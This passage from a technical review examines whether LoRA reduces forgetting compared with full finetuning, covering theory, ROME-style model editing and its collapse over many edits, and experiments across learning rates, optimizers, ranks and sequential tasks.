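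These results concern which updates exist, but training may never find them. In small tests at width 16, Zeng and Lee reached an error near zero at rank 8, the rank their theory predicts. Below that rank, gradient training of ReLU networks gave lower error than the updates from their proof, so a close approximation probably needs a lower rank than the theorem gives.

### When protection does carry through

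Protecting every layer protects the whole model in one case. If each update maps to zero every activation that its matrix receives when the original model processes a prompt, the finetuned model's output on that prompt is exactly the same as before.

The proof is by induction over the adapted matrices, in the order the model uses them. Nothing before the first one has changed, so it receives its original activations. Its update maps these to zero, so its outputs are also unchanged. Now suppose that every adapted matrix up to some point gives its original outputs. Finetuning has not changed the operations between that point and the next adapted matrix, such as normalisation, attention and the nonlinear functions, so the next matrix also receives its original activations. Its update maps these to zero, so its outputs are unchanged too. Every adapted matrix therefore gives its original outputs,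 and the model's output is unchanged.

If the updates map the activations of every prompt token to zero, the first token of the answer stays the same, whatever the rank or size of the updates. The condition has to hold for every prompt token because attention carries a change at one token to later ones. For the rest of the answer to stay the same, the updates must also map the activations of the answer's tokens to zero.

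Ordinary training has practically no chance of meeting this condition by accident. For a 500-token prompt and a model with 32 blocks and seven adapted matrices in each, a rank-16 update must satisfy 16 equations for each of 112,000 activations, or about 1.8 million equations (fewer if some activations are linear combinations of others). One could enforce the equations for this prompt, because its activations span at most 500 dimensions at each matrix. But further prompts usually add dimensions until the activations span the whole input space, and then only a zero update satisfies the equations.

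If the updates ignore the old activations only approximately, errors can build up. Let e be the deviation of a layer's input from its original activation x. The layer's output then deviates by

(W + ΔW)(x + e) − Wx = ΔWx + (W + ΔW)e.

Measuring ΔWx on the original activations captures only the change each layer's own update adds, and misses the deviation carried forward from earlier layers. If every layer lengthened that deviation by 10%, it would be about 21 times as long after 32 layers. Layers can also shrink deviations, so the outcome depends on the network.

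### Depth in a model of attention

Koubbi and colleagues use a toy model to describe in more detail how deviations grow with depth. They treat tokens as particles and depth as the time over which attention moves them. Every layer uses the same attention head, and the tokens gradually gather in clusters. They count a shift in these clusters as forgetting. Their general bound on the shift grows doubly exponentially with depth, so it is too loose to predict anything about a deep network.

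A special case gives a sharper result. Suppose the value matrix V is symmetric, and equal to the matrix that determines which tokens attend to which. If normalisation keeps all tokens at length 1, they gather at u₁, the eigenvector of V with the largest eigenvalue (an eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks). Let a be the strength of the update ΔV along u₁, b the part of ΔVu₁ perpendicular to u₁, and F the part of ΔV that acts entirely within the directions perpendicular to u₁. The tokens still gather at a single nearby point if

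(λ₁ − λ₂) + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖F‖,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of V. The rank of the update does not appear. A rank-1 update can violate the condition, and a full-rank update can satisfy it if it is small or mostly strengthens u₁.

The effect of a small update can appear only after many layers. Koubbi and colleagues prove that if the update is small enough, the tokens stay near their old clusters up to a certain depth. Under further assumptions about the changed value matrix, at least one token must eventually leave its old cluster. If the updates are random and independent across layers, their effects largely average out unless the updates are large.

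Koubbi and colleagues added random matrices of ranks 4 to 256 to Qwen 3 0.6B, a small open language model, and found that the loss on ordinary text depended on the Frobenius norm and hardly at all on the rank. That fits the formula for random directions in a single layer. With trained LoRA updates, both the norm and the rank mattered. They suggest that training moves updates towards sensitive directions. The trained updates did overlap with the strongest input direction of the value matrices more than random ones would.

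They also tracked the first layer where the hidden representations differed from the original ones by more than 20%. During training, this layer moved from about layer 28, the model's last, to about layer 16. This matches the prediction that the stable stretch shrinks as the update grows. But it does not show that the network amplified early deviations, because each layer's own update also adds a new deviation.

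### A second-order estimate of forgetting

Even a large deviation does no harm if the loss does not respond to it. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, estimate how much finetuning raises the pretraining loss by expanding that loss around the pretrained weights θ:

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ.

Here Δθ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. On the assumption that pretraining ended near a minimum, the gradient ∇L(θ) is about zero and only the last term remains. The update must also be small for the expansion to be accurate.

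Liu, Wang and Zhang make two further approximations so that the last term is usable. They treat layers separately, dropping the entries of H that link one layer to another. They also replace H with the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ggᵀ over pretraining data, where g is the gradient for one example.

As before, the gradient for one activation x is δxᵀ, where δ is the loss gradient at the layer's output. Multiplying the entries of δxᵀ by the matching entries of ΔW and adding them up gives δᵀΔWx. The estimated rise in the loss is therefore

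½E[(δᵀΔWx)²].

The estimated change in loss is zero if the update ignores the inputs, so that ΔWx = 0. It is also zero if the update changes the output only in directions that don't affect the loss, so that ΔWx is perpendicular to δ. For example, if δ = (0, 2), shifting the output by (3, 0) adds nothing to the estimate, while the smaller shift (0, 1) adds 2. Forgetting therefore depends on B as well as A, although A usually determines which inputs the update ignores.

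Liu, Wang and Zhang then assume that the loss is about equally sensitive to all output directions, which makes their estimate proportional to ½E‖ΔWx‖², half the average squared output change. They use this simpler formula to explain why full finetuning with the pretraining optimizer gave a better learning-forgetting tradeoff than LoRA in their experiments. But it treats every output change as harmful, even one that does not affect the loss.

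Treating layers separately can miss much of the change in the whole model. In the two-layer example above, the estimate is zero for each update, although together they change the output from 1 to 11. Contributions can also add up across layers. If 224 adapted matrices each change the loss on the same example by the same amount and in the same direction, the square of the summed changes is 224 times the sum of their squares.

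The estimate is also unreliable when the model gives the correct next token a probability near 1. In that case δ is close to zero, and so is the estimate for any ΔW, but a large enough update could still change the prediction.

### Editing one fact with a rank-one update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which uses the matrix C to change a single fact in a language model. For instance, it can make the model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME changes one feedforward matrix in a middle layer.

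Let k be the activation that this matrix receives at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle"), averaged over texts with different random openings. Let v be an output that makes the model give the new answer, which ROME finds by gradient descent. The update must satisfy (W + ΔW)k = v. Among all the updates that do, ROME uses the one that minimises E‖ΔWx‖² on ordinary text:

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

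Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The factor C⁻¹ makes the update respond less to directions in which ordinary activations are large. Suppose C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and k = (1, 1). Without C, the natural update responds to the direction (1, 1)/2, and its average squared output change is about 25‖v − Wk‖². ROME's update responds to roughly (0.01, 0.99), which reduces the average squared change to 0.99‖v − Wk‖². Both updates have rank 1 and make the layer output exactly v for k.

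To test this, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, with questions about related subjects that the edit should leave alone. Before editing, GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, preferred the right answer on 83% of these questions. This fell to 79% after a ROME edit and to 10% after finetuning a single layer with Adam. ROME also limits the update in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from C. And since C is an average, inputs that are rare in Wikipedia contribute little to it, so an edit may change the model's output for them a lot.

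### What happens after many edits

A single rank-one edit can also disable a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports such collapses in all three language models studied. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other language tasks. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, one edit disabled the model. The same edit also disabled the model when they applied it before any others. On average, disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, although both kinds had rank one.

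A bug caused much of this. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the official code mixed two versions of k, one averaged over random openings and one from the plain prompt. The denominator then combined two different vectors and could come close to zero, which made the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) attributes collapse after one edit to the same bug and to the unusual representation of a text's first token.

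The corrected code let GPT-J take 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse, but the damage still accumulated. After all the edits, the model gave the right answer the higher probability on 60% of neighbouring questions, compared with 81% when Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made each edit on a fresh copy. The total update was also no longer low-rank, since the sum of n rank-one edits can have rank as high as n.

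The norm of the edited matrices also rises with the number of edits, while the norms of the other matrices stay constant (*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, 2025). Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) report in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that this growth gives the edited layers an outsized share in the model's output. They made 10,000 edits with no loss on other tasks by limiting the norm and stopping each edit's optimisation early.

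Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain the growth as a feedback loop. In the simple case where C is the identity, one edit changes the squared Frobenius norm of W by

(‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²)/‖k‖².

The matrix W grows whenever the new output v is longer than the old output Wk. In their measurements, a larger W led to longer new outputs, which grew faster than the old ones, so the norm of W rose roughly exponentially. To fix this, they rescale each v to the typical length for the unedited model.

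They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. Edit success was 98%, compared with 51% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. But the score on neighbouring questions fell from 90% before editing to 60%. Limiting the norm prevented the collapse, but many related facts were still altered.

The direction of the edits may matter as well as their size. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits on the same model. Its strongest singular directions became nearly perpendicular to the original ones, and general performance collapsed over the same period. Filtering the edits to keep them out of the strongest directions helped, which suggests that the rotation was part of the cause. However, performance began to fall rapidly after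 about 1,000 edits, while the overall similarity between the strongest part of the matrix and its original dropped sharply only after about 1,500.

Repeated edits can also make C out of date. Editing one layer does not change that layer's inputs for a given text, but editing several layers, as MEMIT does, changes the inputs to the later ones. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the principal axes of hidden representations drift quickly under repeated editing, especially the axes with the least variation. C⁻¹ steers edits towards directions in which activations were small when C was computed, so such drift could undermine the protection.

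Damage does not have to accumulate with every edit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied two editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that stayed stable over 20,000 edits. Both editors rescale activations and gradients using running averages from all edits so far, and performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed this step. Early edits also made later ones work better. They attribute the stability to updates that become nearly perpendicular to one another and stay bounded in size. Liu, Zhu and colleagues got much worse results from the same two editors, with edit success of 60% and 65% on CounterFact. They made edits one at a time, while Ma and colleagues made them in batches of 100, which may explain some of the difference.

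## Experiments comparing LoRA with full finetuning on one task

Most of the evidence that LoRA forgets less than full finetuning comes from experiments that train one copy of a model with each method on the same data, then test both copies on the new task and on unrelated ones. The results conflict, largely because forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and teams chose it in different ways.

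### Llama-2 on code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on programming and on maths, each in two ways. In continued pretraining, they trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or web pages about maths. In instruction finetuning, they trained it on questions with answers, either 73 million tokens of programming problems or 103 million tokens of maths word problems, for 1 to 16 passes through the data (epochs).

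They first searched for the best learning rate for each method. Then, for each length of training, they trained one model with full finetuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They applied LoRA to all seven matrices in each block, with α = 2r. They measured learning in code with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and in maths with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The old-task score is the average on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. Random guessing would give an average of about 0.33.

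| Training | Best new-task score, full | Best new-task score, LoRA (r = 256) | Old-task score, full | Old-task score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 (r = 256) |
| Code, instruction finetuning | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (r = 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 (r = 256) |
| Maths, instruction finetuning | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 (r = 256) |

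The best new-task scores and the old-task scores can come from different checkpoints (saved copies of the model). In maths instruction finetuning, for example, full finetuning reached its best GSM8K score after 4 epochs, but the old-task score in the table is from epoch 16. Someone who wanted only the maths score would have stopped at epoch 4, when the model had forgotten less of the old tasks.

LoRA did best on code. In continued pretraining, it kept far more of the old performance than full finetuning but learned less. After 20 billion tokens, the rank-256 model scored about as well on HumanEval as full finetuning did after 4 billion. Full finetuning still appeared to forget more when compared fairly, at checkpoints with the same HumanEval score. In instruction finetuning, the rank-256 model matched full finetuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. Ranks 16 and 64 learned less, scoring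 0.358 and 0.417 after 4 epochs.

In continued pretraining for maths, by contrast, the two methods had roughly the same learning-forgetting tradeoff at first, but from about 4 billion tokens full finetuning scored far higher on GSM8K without forgetting more. In instruction finetuning for maths, full finetuning had a slightly better tradeoff throughout. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better tradeoff for code and full finetuning for maths, but say that differences between the datasets make it hard to tell whether the methods differ fundamentally. This is a weaker claim than the paper's title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, might suggest.

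The training data affected forgetting at least as much as the method did. Code caused more forgetting than maths, and instruction finetuning caused more than continued pretraining. The maths web pages caused the least. They consist largely of ordinary English sentences, so training on them may partly rehearse what the model already knew, leaving little forgetting for LoRA to prevent. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of conversations and other language tasks, LoRA matched full finetuning even at low ranks and caused less forgetting after 6 epochs.

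### Comparisons at equal accuracy

LoRA might forget less only because it learns less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* by comparing models that had learned a new task about equally well. They finetuned RoBERTa-base, which is much smaller than Llama-2-7B, on six classification tasks, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. RoBERTa fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so they measured forgetting by how badly the finetuned models filled in hidden words in a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text.

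LoRA forgot less on all six tasks, and its accuracy was close to that of full finetuning on most of them. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full finetuning scored 87.5% and the LoRA models scored 86.8% to 87.4%. But at rank 64, LoRA scored 3 to 4 points lower than full finetuning on two common-sense tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues also report less forgetting under LoRA in Llama-2-7B, but they used checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues trained, so this is not an independent replication.

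In other settings, LoRA forgot more than full finetuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. After 5 epochs the accuracies were similar, but forgetting rose with the learning rate and exceeded that of full finetuning at high rates. The number of intruder dimensions, which are new and strong singular directions in the finetuned matrices, also rose. When α was fixed at 8 instead of 2r, accuracy on the new task was about the same, but the models forgot much more. At rank 64, this change lowers the scale γ from 2 to 0.125. A smaller γ does not guarantee a smaller update, because training can make A and B larger to compensate.

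The learning-rate experiment also shows a weakness of matching models by accuracy. Once accuracy levels off, further training can keep increasing forgetting. Many checkpoints then have the same accuracy but very different amounts of forgetting, so the result depends on which ones the researchers compare. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained their full-finetuning models at a single learning rate, and another rate or an earlier stop might have given the same accuracy with less forgetting.

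Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* that LoRA did not forget less than full finetuning when both learned the same amount. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, then trained it on the questions it got wrong. They counted a training question as "learned" if the model answered it correctly after training, and counted a question as "forgotten" if the model answered it correctly before training but not after.

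| Dataset | Learned, full | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full | Forgotten, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CommonsenseQA | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

The totals are almost identical, at about 22% of the 3,215 questions the model had originally answered correctly. But the experiment tested only one LoRA setup, with rank 16 on the attention matrices alone. It also used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of the usual AdamW.

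SGD did badly here even without LoRA. In the same paper, full finetuning with Adam learned all 704 of the MedQA training questions and forgot 181 old ones, while SGD learned 191 and forgot 264. Yang and colleagues did not report results for LoRA with Adam. Some of the changes under SGD may not reflect changes in knowledge. Random guessing on four-option questions would correct a quarter of the previously wrong answers, and SGD corrected 25% to 32% of them across the four datasets. A new preference for certain answer letters could account for some of the questions learned and some of those forgotten. The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that low rank guarantees less forgetting, but it is weak evidence about how LoRA behaves under normal training.

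### The learning rate

Researchers usually choose a learning rate by performance on the new task, which can make full finetuning look worse than it would at a lower rate. In a made-up example, full finetuning scores 64 on the new task and 55 on the old ones at a high learning rate, and 62 and 61 at a lower rate. LoRA scores 61 and 60 at its best rate. If we pick each method's rate by its new-task score, we use the high rate for full finetuning, and LoRA learns less and forgets less. But at the lower rate, full finetuning scores higher than LoRA on both the new and old tasks.

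Liu, Wang and Zhang found this pattern in real models. They first pretrained a 123-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 8 billion tokens of public web text. Because they knew exactly what the pretraining data was, they could measure forgetting as the loss on held-out text from the same source. They then finetuned the model on maths word problems, using four learning rates for full finetuning and five for LoRA, with LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 32 and 128. They evaluated checkpoints throughout each run to find the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each method could reach.

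In comparisons of the checkpoints that had learned the most, LoRA generally forgot less than full finetuning. Over the whole sweep, however, for every LoRA checkpoint, some full-finetuning checkpoint had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full finetuning also had the better tradeoff in Llama-2-7B, trained for one epoch on the maths word problems that Biderman and colleagues used. These runs covered four learning rates per method and LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256.

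Liu, Wang and Zhang also reproduced the earlier result from their own Llama runs. When they kept only the learning rate with the best maths score for each method, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full finetuning. When they chose smaller learning rates, full finetuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Higher learning rates generally improved the maths score somewhat but greatly increased forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang cite concurrent work by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), who also stress the effect of the learning rate on forgetting.

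The two sets of results therefore apply to different ways of choosing the learning rate. People who tune it only for the new task, as many do, may well see less forgetting with LoRA, but full finetuning may work better for those who also measure forgetting and will accept slightly worse performance on the new task to reduce it.

The two papers also disagree less than they seem to. Biderman and colleagues had already found that full finetuning had the better tradeoff in maths instruction finetuning, the case Liu, Wang and Zhang tested on Llama. Their evidence for LoRA came from code, which the Llama experiment did not include. The Llama experiment also lasted one epoch, whereas Biderman and colleagues trained for up to 16 and saw forgetting grow with time. A lower learning rate might close the gap between 0.545 and 0.617 after code pretraining, but neither paper tests this.

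Poorly controlled learning rates are common in this field. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) reviewed 64 papers that introduce methods that, like LoRA, train few parameters. Only seven clearly document a separate learning rate search for the new method and its main competitor, with at least three candidates each and selection on validation data. Only nine report uncertainty from repeated training runs of both methods. Biderman and colleagues tuned learning rates carefully but trained one model per condition, so a difference as small as 0.616 against 0.613 means very little.

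### The optimizer

The choice of optimizer can change the tradeoff between learning and forgetting even in full finetuning, which can change every weight and puts no limit on the update's rank. Liu, Wang and Zhang ran full finetuning with AdamW, SGD and Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales each step so that its singular values are nearly equal. Models had the best tradeoff when they were finetuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining, whether AdamW or Muon. Models finetuned with SGD performed reasonably well on the new tasks but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

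Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, compared LoRA with full finetuning under both Adam and Muon. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths problems for one epoch, using rank 8 for LoRA, and chose the learning rate separately for each combination of optimizer and finetuning method. They measured forgetting on five common-sense and science benchmarks, leaving out tests on which full finetuning caused negligible forgetting. They averaged scores over three runs.

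| Method | GSM8K (%) | Old tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | 63.5 |
| Full finetuning, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Full finetuning, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

With Adam, LoRA showed the usual tradeoff. It gained about 2 points less than full finetuning on the new task and forgot slightly less, losing 5.8 points on the old tasks compared with 6.7 for full finetuning. This benefit is small, and on one of the five benchmarks, the easier half of the ARC science questions, LoRA lost slightly more than full finetuning. With Muon, LoRA did better than full finetuning on both the new task and the old ones.

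Qu and colleagues attribute the Muon result to a mismatch with Adam, the optimizer used to pretrain Llama-2. In their view, Muon's steps disrupt weights trained with Adam, and LoRA limits the disruption by limiting the update. If so, LoRA's benefit depends partly on how badly full finetuning performs. A comparison that gives full finetuning an unsuitable optimizer or learning rate will make LoRA look more protective than it is.

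### Experiments that vary the rank

If a low rank protects old abilities, forgetting should rise with the rank. Biderman and colleagues found that higher-rank models both learned more and forgot more, most consistently in instruction finetuning. They suggest using the rank to set the balance between learning and forgetting. But raising the rank could have much the same effect as training for longer, which also increases both. Low rank is useful as protection only if a lower-rank model forgets less for the same amount of learning.

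Liu, Wang and Zhang found the reverse in their small model. Once they considered all learning rates, higher ranks generally had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LoRA protects old abilities through its large null space. In layers of width 768, a rank-4 update has a null space of 764 dimensions and a rank-128 update has one of 640, yet the rank-128 runs could generally learn as much while forgetting less. One possible reason is that, as the calculation for a random A showed, a lower rank can interfere more with unrelated inputs for the same effect on a training example. Liu, Wang and Zhang did not test that explanation.

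Their Llama runs show how easily the learning rate can distort a comparison between ranks. When they chose each model's learning rate by its maths score, rank 64 forgot more than rank 256, because training at rank 256 had broken down at the highest learning rate and the best remaining run used a lower one. Someone who saw only the selected models might have concluded that raising the rank reduces forgetting.

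Keeping the learning rate constant does not solve the problem. When Qu and colleagues did this and varied the rank on the maths task, forgetting rose steadily with rank under Adam, whereas under Muon it first fell, then rose rapidly beyond ranks of about 32 to 64. They suggest that very low ranks have too little capacity to learn the task without disrupting what the model already knows.

At a fixed learning rate, higher ranks probably also gave larger updates. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, one for each row of A. If the entries of A and B have similar sizes at every rank, and the products have random signs, the typical entry of BA grows with √r. Going from rank 8 to rank 128 would then make the update four times as large, and more if the products tend to have the same sign. Setting α = 2r, as Qu and colleagues did in their other rank experiments, keeps γ at 2, which does not offset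 this growth. The steady rise under Adam could be due to larger updates, higher rank or both.

In their main RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate constant. Since α was 2r, the learning rate was inversely proportional to the rank, falling from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. That may be a sensible way to get similar accuracies, but a difference in forgetting between rank 1 and rank 64 could then come from the learning rate.

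None of these experiments varied the rank while holding the size of the trained update fixed. Koubbi and colleagues controlled the size in their test with random matrices, but that result may not carry over to trained updates, which point in particular directions.

### Comparing LoRA with other small adapters

Li and colleagues compared LoRA with five other methods that train a similar number of parameters. The results show how much forgetting varies among small adapters, but not whether LoRA forgets less than full finetuning, which was not among the six methods.

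Li and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 maths or coding examples, chose a separate learning rate for each method, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. They also trained an image generator to depict a particular cat and measured how much its images for unrelated prompts changed.

LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings (4 of 6 in maths, both in coding, and 3 of 4 in image generation), though some of the margins were tiny. After coding training in Qwen, the loss rose by 0.0016 for LoRA and 0.0019 for DoRA, the runner-up, a difference well within the variation between seeds. But with the smallest adapters in Qwen's maths training, the selection procedure gave LoRA a high learning rate, and LoRA forgot the most of the six methods.

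The differences were much larger in Llama's coding runs. The table lists them with the maximum possible rank of each method's change to a weight matrix, which follows from the method's formula. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are programming tests.

| Method | Highest rank of the change | Rise in loss | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | r | 0.011 | 37.0 | 54.8 |
| DoRA | full | 0.014 | 37.8 | 56.1 |
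| HRA | number of reflections | 0.015 | 35.6 | 55.6 |
| MiLoRA | 2r | 0.023 | 37.8 | 54.1 |
| OFT | full | 0.025 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| PiSSA | 2r | 0.043 | 40.5 | 53.9 |

DoRA adds a LoRA update and then rescales each row of the resulting matrix. The rescaling alone can change W in every input direction, so DoRA's total change to W isn't limited to a low rank and has no guaranteed null space. DoRA still caused only slightly more forgetting than LoRA, and it scored higher on both programming tests.

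PiSSA trains the same factors as LoRA but initializes them from the components of W with the largest singular values, which it removes from the frozen part. The total change to W is the trained product minus the initial one, so its rank is at most 2r. At the adapter sizes in these experiments, the change still has a large null space, but PiSSA caused four times as much forgetting as LoRA and three times as much as DoRA. It learned more on one programming test but less on the other, so extra learning does not obviously explain the difference. PiSSA also caused the most forgetting in every complete language-model comparison at equal learning rates and adapter sizes.

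OFT multiplies W by an approximately orthogonal matrix, which can also change every input direction. On maths with the largest adapters in Llama, it forgot less than any other method, with LoRA second. The number of ignored directions poorly predicts forgetting in these experiments, since a method with no guaranteed null space can forget less than LoRA and one with a large null space can forget much more. Where training starts and which directions it changes seem to matter more.

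### Distance from the original model as a predictor

Forgetting may depend simply on how far finetuning moves a model from its starting point. That distance can be measured in the weights or in the outputs, and it can be large by one measure and small by the other.

Qu and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the weights before and after finetuning, which depends on the angle between them. In full finetuning on maths and code, this distance was 5.6 to 7.4 times as large with Muon as with Adam. Muon also caused more forgetting after maths training, as one would expect if a larger distance meant more forgetting. Under LoRA, the distance on these tasks was 0.2 to 0.8 times as large with Muon as with Adam, but Muon still caused more forgetting, with an old-task average of 56.9% compared with 57.7% for Adam.

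This is only one comparison, and the difference is less than a point. But the result fits the single-layer formula for the output change, since distance in weight space doesn't depend on the old activations.

On the programming questions, Biderman and colleagues also tried to limit forgetting in full finetuning with weight decay and with attention dropout, which randomly disables parts of attention during training. Full finetuning with either method learned and forgot about as much as ordinary full finetuning, while rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot less. This does not rule out that staying close to the original weights helps, because weight decay in full finetuning pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values. A penalty on the distance from the original weights would be a better test.

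Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two models' outputs differ. It compares the probabilities the models give to each possible next token. Some reinforcement-learning methods penalize this divergence to keep the finetuned model close to the original. Biderman and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that LoRA could replace such a penalty, but their own evidence is indirect. They generated 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. Full finetuning produced fewer distinct answers than the original model, and LoRA was in between. This measure is rough because it counts two programs as different even if they differ only in spacing, and it covers only the new task, not the old ones.

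One could test whether divergence predicts forgetting by measuring both quantities in LoRA and full-finetuning runs with many ranks and learning rates. If models with the same divergence forgot equally, whatever their rank, then rank would matter only through its effect on divergence. If lower-rank models still forgot less at the same divergence, then low rank would also limit forgetting in some other way.

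### Why these comparisons cannot isolate rank

Switching from full finetuning to LoRA changes several things at once. It limits the rank of the update, freezes W, introduces a randomly initialized A and a scale γ, and applies weight decay to the adapter instead of the original weights. It usually changes the learning rate too. Biderman and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. Some experiments also adapt only the attention matrices, which leaves most of the model unchanged.

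A comparison on one task measures the combined effect of all these choices, which is useful for choosing between two complete training recipes for a similar model and similar data. On that basis, high-rank LoRA is reasonable for programming questions if the alternative is full finetuning tuned only for its HumanEval score. For maths, full finetuning at a moderate learning rate looks better, if there is enough memory. Neither comparison measures how much of the difference comes from rank.

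## Experiments that finetune on several tasks in a row

Models in use often go through several rounds of finetuning, which continual-learning experiments imitate with a sequence of tasks. The results of these experiments conflict even more than those for a single task. In one experiment LoRA almost eliminated forgetting, while in another the model forgot faster with LoRA than with full finetuning.

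Most of these experiments report average forgetting and final accuracy. Forgetting on a task is the model's accuracy right after learning it minus its accuracy at the end of the sequence, and the average covers every task except the last. (Some researchers use the best earlier accuracy instead of the accuracy right after learning.) Final accuracy is the average over all tasks at the end. Together, these measures show how well the model initially learned the tasks. With four tasks, a final accuracy of 70% and average forgetting of 8 points, the model's average accuracy right after learning each task was 70 + ¾ × 8 = 76%.

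### One adapter, merged adapters or separate adapters

The simplest experiments train one adapter on each task in turn. Training on the second task starts from the A and B that the first task produced, and can overwrite them. The total update never exceeds rank r, which can make forgetting unavoidable. Suppose that r = 1, the first task requires the output for (1, 0) to change by (1, 0), and the second requires the output for (0, 1) to change by (0, 1). Only the identity matrix meets both requirements, and it has rank 2, so a rank-1 adapter cannot learn the second task without forgetting the first.

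Another design trains a new adapter for each task and merges it into W before starting the next. Leaving the old adapters unmerged but active gives the same outputs. After T tasks the total change can have rank Tr, so two rank-1 adapters can solve the example. But a new adapter can still change the output for any activation from an earlier task that has a component in the adapter's row space.

Another option is to keep a separate adapter for each task and use one at a time. Training a new adapter then leaves W and the other adapters unchanged, so the model forgets nothing as long as the right adapter is active. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) tested this on 100 image classes split into ten tasks. Separate adapters ended with 98.4% accuracy and no forgetting, while ordinary LoRA at the same rank ended with 86.0% accuracy and 13.5 points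 of forgetting.

A model with a separate adapter for each task needs a way to choose the adapter for each input. Lu and colleagues point out that this makes the model more complex to use. A request that combines two tasks may also not suit any single adapter. *LoRA in LoRA* (2025), which trains models on images and text, therefore uses separate adapters as an upper bound for judging other methods.

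### Opposite results on small language models

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on their six classification tasks in turn and merged the adapter after each one. LoRA and full finetuning did equally well on the first task, MNLI. At every rank, LoRA's performance on earlier tasks fell faster than full finetuning's as training went on, and the lowest ranks did worst. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to intruder dimensions that accumulate from task to task.

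In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey finetunes BERT-base on four tasks in a row. Over five runs, average forgetting was 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 with full finetuning. But full finetuning still had the higher final accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande, FEVER | RTE, MRPC, CoLA, SST-2 |
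| Matrices adapted | All but the embeddings | Query and value |
| Between tasks | Merge, then start a new adapter | Not stated |
| Classification head | Retrained before each test | Not stated |
| Learning rate, full | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.0012 (r = 1) to 0.00002 (r = 64) | 0.00002 (r = 8) |

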